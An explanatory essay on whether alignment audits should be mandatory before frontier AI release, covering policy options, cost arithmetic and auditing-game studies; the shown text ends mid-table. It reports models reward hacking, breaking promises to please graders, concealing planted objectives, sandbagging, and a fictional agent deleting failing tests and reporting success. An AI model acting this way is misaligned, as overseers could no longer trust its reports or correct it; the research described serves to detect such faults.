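# Should alignment audits be required before frontier AI models are released?

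## What an alignment audit is and what a rule before release would change

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or working around instructions. The term comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It describes an experiment in which one group of researchers planted an aim in a model and others looked for it. There the term means a search for hidden objectives, and *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on getting models to report their own aims, adds the condition that the model seems well behaved. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover any "hidden or unintended behaviors", including habits with no aim behind them. The broader sense is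 more useful for a rule about release, because a model can harm customers, for example by deleting their files, whether or not it has a goal.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and laws define them by training compute, spending or revenue. A model is released when its developer makes it available to customers or the public. Developers already test models before release and report the results in a document they call a system card. The dispute is over whether an alignment audit should become a standard part of that testing or a legal condition of release.

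### How training by reward produces aims nobody chose

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, or a reward model, an AI system that imitates human judgement. Training depends on the score, not on what the developer wanted. If the grader regularly makes the same error, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate (a fictional error from Anthropic's experiment), training strengthens the behaviour that the error rewards, along with everything else that scores well. It may also strengthen a general disposition to work out what graders reward and supply it. Researchers call collecting the reward without doing the intended task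 reward hacking.

OpenAI has documented a harmless case. After it launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward meant to encourage that style scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread beyond that setting. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it, and GPT-5.5, which began training before anyone had found the cause, showed the habit too. Staff and users noticed it because the word is conspicuous, not because any test score had dropped.

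Less conspicuous habits are harder to detect. A model that does what its developer intends behaves the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by taking checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (versions saved at particular points in training) and training copies of each on fabricated documents that made opposite claims about the grader. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have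 grown during training. These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results show what reward can produce, not how the o3 that customers used behaved.

### Four checks that people confuse

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, is about to sell a coding agent called Heron. Calder could commission at least four kinds of check, each to answer a question that the other three don't.

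- A **capability evaluation** is a test of what a model can do, whatever it tends to do. Could Heron break into a bank's network if somebody removed its safeguards and told it to?
- In **red teaming**, people play the attacker and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Can a determined user talk Heron out of a refusal?
- In an **alignment audit**, the auditor looks for what the model does unprompted, and why. Given an ordinary job, does Heron ever delete a test that its code fails and then report that everything passed?
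- A **process audit** is a check of whether a company follows its own safety plan. Did Calder run the tests that its plan promises, and did the person with authority to delay the launch see the results?

Heron could do well on any three of these and badly on the fourth. In practice they overlap, because alignment auditors use red-team techniques and capability results affect how far anyone should trust a clean audit. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) listed its alignment audit under the claim that the models lack consistent dangerous goals, and its sabotage tests under a separate claim that they are weak at deception. These claims depend on each other. A model is unlikely to have fooled the auditors unless it is good at deception, in which case it might have done so through evaluation awareness (recognising that it is probably in a test) or sandbagging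 (underperforming on purpose).

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or they can try the tests on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. When the people searching for the flaw do not know what it is, the exercise is an auditing game. Anthropic's 2025 experiment was the first such game to be called an alignment audit.

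The word "audit" alone often means something other than an alignment audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside verification of a company's safety and security claims about risks ranging from misuse and data theft to users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Unintended model behaviour is one of its four risk categories. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides auditing into three layers: the model, the technical systems around it (access controls, logging, monitoring), and the governance above it (who may approve or halt a release). An alignment audit belongs to the model layer, and a process audit mostly to the other two. Someone who supports "AI audits" may mean any of these.

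### Who audits, and what they can see

The developer's own staff are the obvious first auditors because they know the model, have full access to it and can start early. But they have a conflict of interest, since their employer wants to release the model. Gomez and colleagues propose reducing that conflict with an internal audit function that reports to the board, which they say can consist of employees, outside specialists or both.

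A hired outsider is more independent, though the developer still pays and usually sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment for this work, although companies give it model access and computing credits. An outsider can also work inside the company as an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's.

Governments can also audit models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with its own staff, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods the institute developed for evaluating alignment. Brundage and colleagues would rather leave most auditing to private bodies, which they argue can pay higher salaries, can grow faster and are less open to politically motivated investigations. They think government involvement is probably necessary for the most demanding audits. A state can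 also split the job by credentialing private auditors, which California's SB 813 calls independent verification organisations.

More than one of these arrangements can apply to the same case. After four incidents in which Claude models mistakenly had live internet access during security tests, Anthropic assessed the models' alignment itself and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

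What an auditor can access matters about as much as who the auditor is. With **black-box** access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Besides chatting with the model, the auditor can write the first words of its answer and see how it continues, or have it generate the user's side of the conversation, where it may be less guarded. **White-box** access adds the model's internal workings, so the auditor can look for the concepts active while the model writes an answer, or push its internal states in a chosen direction and see what changes. An auditor can also have partial access between these two levels, for instance to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Access to training data is separate and can decide whether an audit succeeds. Of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing game, only the one without access to the data failed. Staff interviews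 and internal records matter most for a process audit, but an alignment auditor can also learn from them which odd behaviours employees have already seen.

Outside evaluators tend to ask for more of all this. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that is aware it is being evaluated could look harmless from outside. That seems right in principle, but the practical gain is less clear, since the automated auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues built did best with black-box tools.

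Deeper audits take longer and cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, mostly through a model's ordinary interface, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with deeper access, internal documents and staff interviews would take months and cost $1 million or more. Both estimates are for the broad kind of audit they describe. Even the more expensive one relies on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

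### Five degrees of obligation

"Required" can also mean several things. The table lists five degrees of obligation, from none to a release gate, which bars a model's release until it meets a stated condition.

| Degree | What the developer has to do | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Nothing | Whatever the developer decides |
| Shared industry standard | Audit by a method that developers have agreed on | Pressure from peers, customers and insurers |
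| Duty to disclose | Publish what audit it did, if any, and what it found | The public knows; the law punishes only silence or false statements |
| Mandatory audit without power to stop release | Undergo an audit that meets legal requirements and give the report to a regulator | The developer may still release |
| Mandatory audit as a release gate | Undergo the audit and satisfy the condition | No release until the model satisfies it |

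Three weeks before launch, an auditor finds that in 4 of every 100 long coding jobs, Heron deletes a failing test and reports success. Retraining would take six weeks, and a competitor plans to launch in four.

When audits are voluntary, Calder has the finding only because it chose to run one. Its managers can delay the release, launch and describe the finding in a paragraph of the system card, or launch and say nothing. The company's safety plan may set conditions for release, but the people who wrote those conditions can also waive them.

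A company that wants to say it complies with a shared standard cannot avoid looking for problems. If the standard requires a minimum number of long coding jobs and an outside reviewer, Calder cannot run ten short jobs and claim to comply. It can still launch on time without complying, but a bank's purchasing department may insist on compliance, or an insurer may charge more without it.

If the law requires disclosure, Calder has to publish the 4% figure, and the bank can restrict Heron's access to its test files before it installs anything. But if the law covers only what a company found, the temptation for Calder comes earlier, when it decides how thoroughly to look for problems, because looking less hard leaves it with less to publish. It could even comply by stating that it conducted no alignment audit.

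A mandatory audit closes that route. A qualified auditor examines Heron whether or not Calder agrees, and the regulator receives the report. Calder may still launch the next morning, but the report is then on file as evidence that it knew what the audit had found. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies demonstrate reasonable care in court, but a bad report that a company ignored would presumably help the other side.

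Only the release gate takes the decision away from Calder. Suppose the gate requires that the model misreport its work in fewer than 1% of jobs. Calder can retrain the model and launch after its competitor. It can add a monitor that restores deleted tests and argue that the condition should apply to the whole product. Or it can dispute the auditor's 4% figure, which depends heavily on which jobs the auditor picked. Measurement quality matters under every degree of requirement, but under the gate a bad measurement alone can block a sound model or let a bad one through.

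### What "audits should be required" leaves open

Even with the degree settled, the sentence still needs to specify what the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company runs a portfolio of models, and that an accurate audit of the best-behaved one can mislead. The same model can also change its behaviour when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. An audit of a Heron checkpoint from early May is therefore limited evidence about the Heron that customers get in June.

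The timing of the audit is equally unsettled. A company may use a model for months before releasing it (internal deployment), and METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is therefore not an adequate framework for managing risk. A late audit would also conflict with release schedules. Gomez and colleagues, using 2024 data, estimated that major releases occur roughly once every 110 days, and the deeper of the two audits that Brundage and colleagues priced would take up a large part of that interval.

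So two people can agree that audits should be required before release and still want very different laws. One wants Calder's own staff to question a near-final Heron for three days and publish a page about it. The other wants a government team with the weights, the training data and a veto to spend two months on the model. The complaint that audits delay useful products barely applies to the first law, and the complaint that companies would be marking their own work doesn't apply to the second. Much of the apparent disagreement about audits probably comes from people having different rules in mind.

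The rule also needs to define a bad result, because many audits will be inconclusive. An auditor might find some odd behaviour but run out of time before establishing its cause. If the rule blocks release only on proof of misalignment, Calder can release Heron. If Calder must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use, the same audit may block the release. Both rules require an audit and can block release, but they differ in whether Calder or the public bears the consequences of an inconclusive result.

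## The arguments for and against a requirement

Calder, the fictional company whose coding agent sometimes deletes failing tests, has an ordinary commercial reason to launch anyway. The figures here are invented. The fault would cost customers and their clients $30 million, of which Calder would pay $6 million in refunds and settlements. Repairs would take six weeks. If Calder waits and its competitor doesn't, Calder loses $40 million in contracts. If both wait, each loses $5 million in postponed sales.

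On its own, Calder would give up $40 million to save $6 million, so it launches. Making it pay the whole $30 million wouldn't change that. A rule that held both companies to the same audit would, provided the competitor's agent has a similar fault. Waiting would then cost Calder $5 million and save it $6 million, and it would save everybody else $24 million. (If the competitor's agent is sound, Calder loses the contracts to a better product, which is how a market should work.)

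### Why developers may audit too little

Most of the harm in this example falls on people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, finds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer may lose market share to a less cautious one if it holds a model back for more testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

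*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that a developer can underinvest in safety even when accidents hurt only its own business customers. In the model, one provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice. The provider's safety work helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole. A legal minimum raises spending, but a strict one also cuts profits, which can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies pay for accidents. Harm to people who have no contract with the provider or the agencies would presumably make the underinvestment worse, since nobody negotiates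 on their behalf.

Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because the developer knows far more than they do about how it built and tested the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a launch early. The developer itself may not know about an alignment problem. OpenAI, for example, traced its models' "goblin" habit only after customers were already using a model that had it. In such cases, a requirement would help mainly by making somebody look for problems, rather than by revealing what the company already knows.

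The market could solve part of the problem without a requirement. If a model's failures lose money for the developer's customers, published audit results would help them choose a safer model. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage in winning contracts. But customers have little reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers, and some developers don't focus on selling to businesses. Buyers' lack of information is therefore a good argument for publishing audit results, while the argument for requiring audits before release depends on harm to third parties or a race to launch.

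### Who wants a requirement

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should vet frontier models before release, as it does medicines and cars, and bar any that fail. He considers voluntary review too weak because developers can withdraw from it, and because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has a budget of only $15 million. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that under his proposal, testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the US.

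The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the law has to intervene before a catastrophe, because insurance and lawsuits depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could.

These proposals mostly concern dangerous capabilities and catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Hassabis's version includes tests for deceptive capabilities, but these measure whether a model can deceive, so they are capability evaluations. The argument about incentives also applies to alignment audits, but the assumption that a few weeks of testing can tell a safe model from an unsafe one may not hold for them.

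A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release only among the companies it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments face the same trade-off as companies, especially if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. The condition on US deployment that Hassabis proposes would apply to foreign developers that sell in the United States, but they could still take customers elsewhere while American companies wait.

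### Immature methods, and rules that freeze them

The technical objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit alignment reliably. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in US government agencies, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, likewise describes assessment as an open technical challenge because evaluations often fail to measure what the assessor wants to measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, goes further in *What Should Be Done* (2026), arguing that developers learn what good safety practice looks like only from large-scale real use, which a pre-release requirement delays.

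Nguyen and colleagues still want a standards body, but they would have it certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single moment. The body would also say openly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. This is sensible, but it replaces much of the alignment audit with a process audit. Sexton proposes releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, which would provide some experience of how the models are used before everyone has access.

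Methodologists and policymakers both see the immaturity of alignment audits as a reason for caution about their verdicts. This objection succeeds against a release requirement that treats passing today's tests as proof of safety. It is much weaker against a requirement to test models and report the findings, because imperfect tests can still find problems. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found problems that developers fixed before release.

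A related worry is that the law will lock in today's tests. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but acknowledge that companies optimise for a measure once it becomes a compliance target (Goodhart's law), and that traditional standards take years to change while AI capabilities change within months. Ball wrote in June 2026 that a federal safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

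The usual reply is to put the goals in the law and leave the methods to a body that can revise them. Brundage and colleagues propose this, on the model of financial regulation, and it answers the complaint that statutes change too slowly. But they acknowledge that loose standards let companies shop for a lenient auditor and let auditors cut corners. Somebody also has to decide what the goals mean in a given case, so a less specific law gives more discretion to whoever administers the requirement.

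### Cost and delay

The audit fee is a weak argument against a requirement for the largest developers. Even a deeper audit, at $1 million or more, is small compared with the $518 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to the Common Dreams article. The fee would burden a smaller company more, as would the staff time needed to prepare secure access for auditors. The nonprofit's researchers have warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Legislators can largely avoid this by applying the duty only above a high threshold of compute or spending. But the threshold doesn't help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, and Tsoy's result about strict rules driving a provider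 out applies most naturally to such a company.

Delaying a release is more expensive. Ball explains that a developer recovers a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each lost week matters. If an audit requirement delays every competitor equally, those months mostly start later rather than becoming fewer, and auditors can do some of their work while the developer finishes the model. This answers the objection if the review is short and has a fixed deadline, but not if it has no end date or if foreign developers exempt from the requirement keep releasing models. Users also wait longer for a useful product, and delaying every developer equally doesn't compensate them.

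### Who decides

The events of 2026 make it easy to imagine officials misusing a release gate. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton says the administration acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation, and never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published its framework.

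Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that power with so few clear limits threatens constitutionally protected expression. It is unclear whether the law treats a model's weights as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. Alignment audits seem to pose a greater risk to free speech than tests for bioweapons knowledge. An official who can block a model for deceiving users has to decide what counts as deception, and on a contested political subject that could mean judging opinions.

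Sexton replies that the government already has an effective veto, so a statute with published criteria, time limits and reversible decisions would reduce the government's discretion. Anthropic's draft bill narrows the power further. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A suspension would require an imminent threat that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

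Safeguards like these do answer much of the objection, but at a cost to the gate. Heron's deleted tests would come nowhere near the threshold. Nor, probably, would an auditor's finding that a model has a hidden aim of unknown consequence, because a judge could hardly call the threat imminent. The better a gate protects companies from arbitrary officials, the less often an alignment audit will be able to close it. (The draft's author is also a company that it would regulate.)

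### What a pass is worth

Even a well-run audit may create false confidence. Financial auditing has long had this problem. The public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, though auditors promise less, a mismatch that Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap. How much confidence an alignment audit deserves depends on how common misalignment is, how often the audit catches it, and how often it flags an aligned model by mistake.

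All the inputs in the following example are inventions. Suppose that 5% of frontier models are seriously misaligned, and that an audit catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned after it passes is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.020}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

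The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 models, along with a version in which misaligned models behave well during testing and the detection rate falls to 10%.

| | Audit catches 60% of misaligned models | Audit catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that fail | 30 | 5 |
| Sound models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 20 | 45 |
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
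| Chance of misalignment after a pass | 2.3% | 5% |
| Chance of misalignment after a fail | 24% | 5% |

If an audit detects 60% of misaligned models, a pass cuts the risk that a model is misaligned by a little more than half. A fail raises that risk nearly fivefold, but about three out of four failures are false alarms because sound models are much more common. If the audit detects only 10%, misaligned and sound models fail equally often, so the result gives no information about whether a model is misaligned. A regulator might not notice the difference, since the overall pass rate would be 87.5% with the better audit and 90% with the worse one. Experiments with planted flaws give some idea of real detection rates, but only for flaws that researchers know how to plant.

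### When a requirement is worth its cost

A gate does better than no audit at all when

$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,D + A$$

Here *p* is the share of models that are misaligned, *d* is the share of those that the audit catches, and *f* is the share of aligned models that it wrongly flags. *H* is the harm averted by stopping a misaligned model, *D* is the loss from holding back an aligned one, and *A* is the price of an audit. Suppose *D* is $50 million, which is also an invented figure, and *A* is $1 million. If the audit catches 60% of misaligned models, the requirement pays for itself when stopping one averts more than about $192 million of harm.

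The formula gives $1.15 billion with 10% detection, but that figure is misleading because the gate would then block a tenth of all models at random. It would be better to block every model if releasing the average one does more harm than good, and to block none otherwise. So a gate first needs a test that misaligned models fail clearly more often than sound ones.

A requirement also depends on developers repairing models that fail. If Calder can resubmit an unchanged Heron and each audit is an independent draw, a misaligned model's chance of getting through rises from 40% on one attempt to 64% on two and 78% on three. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that when a test has a known error rate, some non-compliant models always get through, which gives their developers a reason to game the process. In a large market, the chance of passing is worth a modest testing fee. Retraining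 against the audit may be worse than resubmitting an unchanged model, since it could teach the model to pass without removing the fault.

If audits are required but a fail doesn't block release, the effect of the requirement depends on what the developer does after a fail. In the 60% example, a failed model has a 24% chance of being misaligned, and holding it back is a net benefit to society if the harm averted exceeds about $158 million. A developer that bore the full $50 million cost of the delay but only a tenth of the harm would hold the model back only if the harm exceeded about $1.6 billion. If the harm fell between those two figures, the developer would release the model unless a rule prevented it, even though society would be better off if the model were held back. This is the market-failure argument for blocking release. A race to launch widens the range because the developer would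 also lose contracts by waiting.

Requiring an audit but keeping its results secret would achieve very little with a company this self-interested. Such a company would commission the audit voluntarily once the possible harm passed about $1.9 billion, so the requirement would change its behaviour only when the possible harm was between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion. Most of the value comes from other people seeing the report. If a bad result on file with a regulator makes the developer expect to pay for half the harm instead of a tenth, its threshold for holding back the model falls to about $317 million of possible harm.

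Critics of weak oversight also argue that reviews need consequences. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected in May to a plan under which officials would review models without necessarily being able to block them, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Governments could impose consequences without blocking releases, for example by refusing to buy unaudited models. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a middle course between doing nothing and an industry-wide mandate.

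### How a pass can do harm

The example so far assumes that passing an audit doesn't change anyone's behavior. Suppose that without an audit, a developer monitors its models closely after release and catches 80% of the misaligned ones before they do serious damage. Of the 50 misaligned models in 1,000, 10 do serious damage. If a required audit catches 60% of the misaligned models before release and the monitoring stays the same, 20 reach customers and 4 do serious damage. But if the developer is reassured by the pass and cuts its monitoring until it catches only 40%, 12 do serious damage, which is more than with no audit.

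The audit breaks even if monitoring still catches half of the misaligned models that reach customers. If misaligned models evade the audit, 45 of them reach customers, and monitoring must catch about 78% to break even. A company that had been catching 80% could then hardly relax its monitoring without making the audit worse than no audit.

An audit can also make other people less careful. The bank that bought Heron might stop restricting the model's access to test files once it sees a certificate. Legislators might protect developers from lawsuits in return for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. The danger is greater if the developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

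Their remedy for stale or overstated results is a certificate that lists its assumptions, states how much assurance it gives, and lapses when the model or its safeguards change materially. A law could add that a pass never reduces the developer's liability or its duty to monitor. These measures answer the false-confidence objection reasonably well for Calder's own conduct, because a regulator can check whether it still monitors Heron. They do less about the bank, which may read only the word "pass". Since nobody knows the real equivalent of the 2.3%, an honest certificate would have to list the faults the audit could have missed.

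## Whether auditors find hidden objectives planted in test models

Nobody can measure how often audits catch the faults of released models, because nobody has a complete list of those faults. Researchers instead use auditing games, in which they plant a known fault in a model and test whether auditors find it. In the game that Anthropic published in March 2025, three of the four teams found the planted objective. That result depends heavily on how the researchers built the model, so it doesn't establish a general catch rate of 75%.

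### How Anthropic planted the aim

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They generated many fake blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that treated these errors as established fact, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. The model learned about the errors from this training but did not yet act on them. A second round of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors, and the researchers left out the other five to use as a test.

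The model was trained on 47 of the 52 behaviours, but it also showed the other five. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have had no reason to do so, since the behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. The trained model also exploited new reward-model errors that the researchers described to it only during testing. Training had therefore produced a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and the researchers could grade auditors on whether they found that aim as well as the habits.

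At first the model readily explained all this when asked. The researchers trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models give such admissions low scores.

### What the four teams did

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what it was or how training had caused it. Three of the four teams could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, every team received one of the 52 behaviours as an example and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data access traced the behaviour to errors in reward models and produced the list.

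The teams made some progress by chatting with the model. They catalogued odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate in it, and asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also started its reply with a private note about what to avoid mentioning, and the model sometimes continued the note by naming reward models. Finally, they had it write the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to conceal its objective only when speaking as the assistant.

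Auditors can search a model's training data with a semantic search engine, which converts each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine then ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. A search for "AI systems behaving in unintended ways" can therefore find documents that use none of those words.

Reading a model's internals takes more explanation. While the model processes a word, its state at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a concept that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

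$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here *h* is the model's state, *b* is a constant, *d_i* is the pattern for feature *i*, and *f_i(h)* is the strength of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Researchers read the passages where a feature is strongest to learn what it stands for. To test whether it affects the model's behaviour, they remove it from the sum or enlarge it and see whether the answer changes.

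The fastest team searched the model's features. One researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, browsed the features that became active, and found one that was activated most strongly by passages from the fake documents about reward models. This took 90 minutes. Once a team had found those documents, it could read the errors listed in them or ask the model about the subject.

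Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first because the team seemed to have used an autoencoder to extract a hidden thought from the model. They then ran the same sentence through an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which found the documents just as well, so the autoencoder had no advantage over a search engine in this case.

Examining the model's internal features worked better when the auditor began with a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for chocolate omelettes returns more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote its recipe included some for reward-model errors as well as some for cooking, and switching the error features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. This is good evidence that internal tools can link a behaviour to its cause, but much weaker evidence that they can find a behaviour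 nobody has noticed.

### How much the planted documents helped

All the successful teams found a small set of training documents that explained the model's whole fault in plain English. Real training data may contain no such documents. A reader pointed out that much of the result might not hold if a model learned its objective during reinforcement learning instead, and one of the researchers agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important to every technique, including the conversational ones. Given an empty prompt, the model produced information about reward-model errors in 2.4% of samples. The researcher called this an artefact of the training and expected the rate to be close to zero if the documents had been mixed into ordinary pre-training data.

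A replication supports his caution. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained the model more heavily to conceal it. In the original model, having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it narrate the assistant's behaviour in the third person revealed them in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner already knew the hidden aim.

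The model's internals still contained some evidence, in a feature that became active whenever the model exploited an error, such as by recommending a film for no reason or adding needless decimal places. The same feature responded to the fake documents, but also to chemistry and technology writing in general, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might well have ignored it. The researchers didn't run a game with this model and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

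Human auditors' success depends a great deal on the auditing game, and they have lost at least one outright. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models to underperform on purpose. The auditors tried ten detection methods, including conversation, inspection of internals and further training, but none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

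### Agents in place of people

A team that has learned a model's hidden objective can't repeat the audit, and four teams are too few to compare methods. Anthropic addressed both problems in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) by using AI agents as auditors, which researchers can run as many times as they like, each time with no memory of earlier runs.

One agent investigated the original game's model with chat, data search and interpretability tools. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, and one of its weaknesses was fixating on early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A perfect judge choosing among four independent reports would do about as well, because at least one of four attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Both the 13% and 42% rates may overstate the agent's ability,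 because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

A second agent had an easier job. Researchers told it which behaviour to look for, and it wrote and ran a test for that behaviour. In 88% of runs the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations at once without knowing what to look for, and surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It did so by producing a large pile of suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. (Anthropic used this agent on Claude 4 before release.)

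Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, lets anyone run that kind of broad search. A researcher briefly describes a situation to explore. An auditing model expands the description into a multi-turn conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools the target tries to use. Another model then scores and summarises the transcript. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis with only minutes of hands-on work. The first tests covered 14 leading models and found behaviours such as deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. It has also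 connected Petri to Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

Nobody can say what share of the faults in real models Petri finds. Measuring that share requires models, preferably many, with a known fault.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for this purpose and released it in February 2026. It covers 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another resembles the fault in Heron, Calder's fictional coding agent. When a programming problem is impossible, the model hard-codes the expected test results and presents them as a complete solution.

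The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour was discovered. Many of the resulting models revealed their behaviour when questioned, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of training concealment gives 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B.

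The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
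|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
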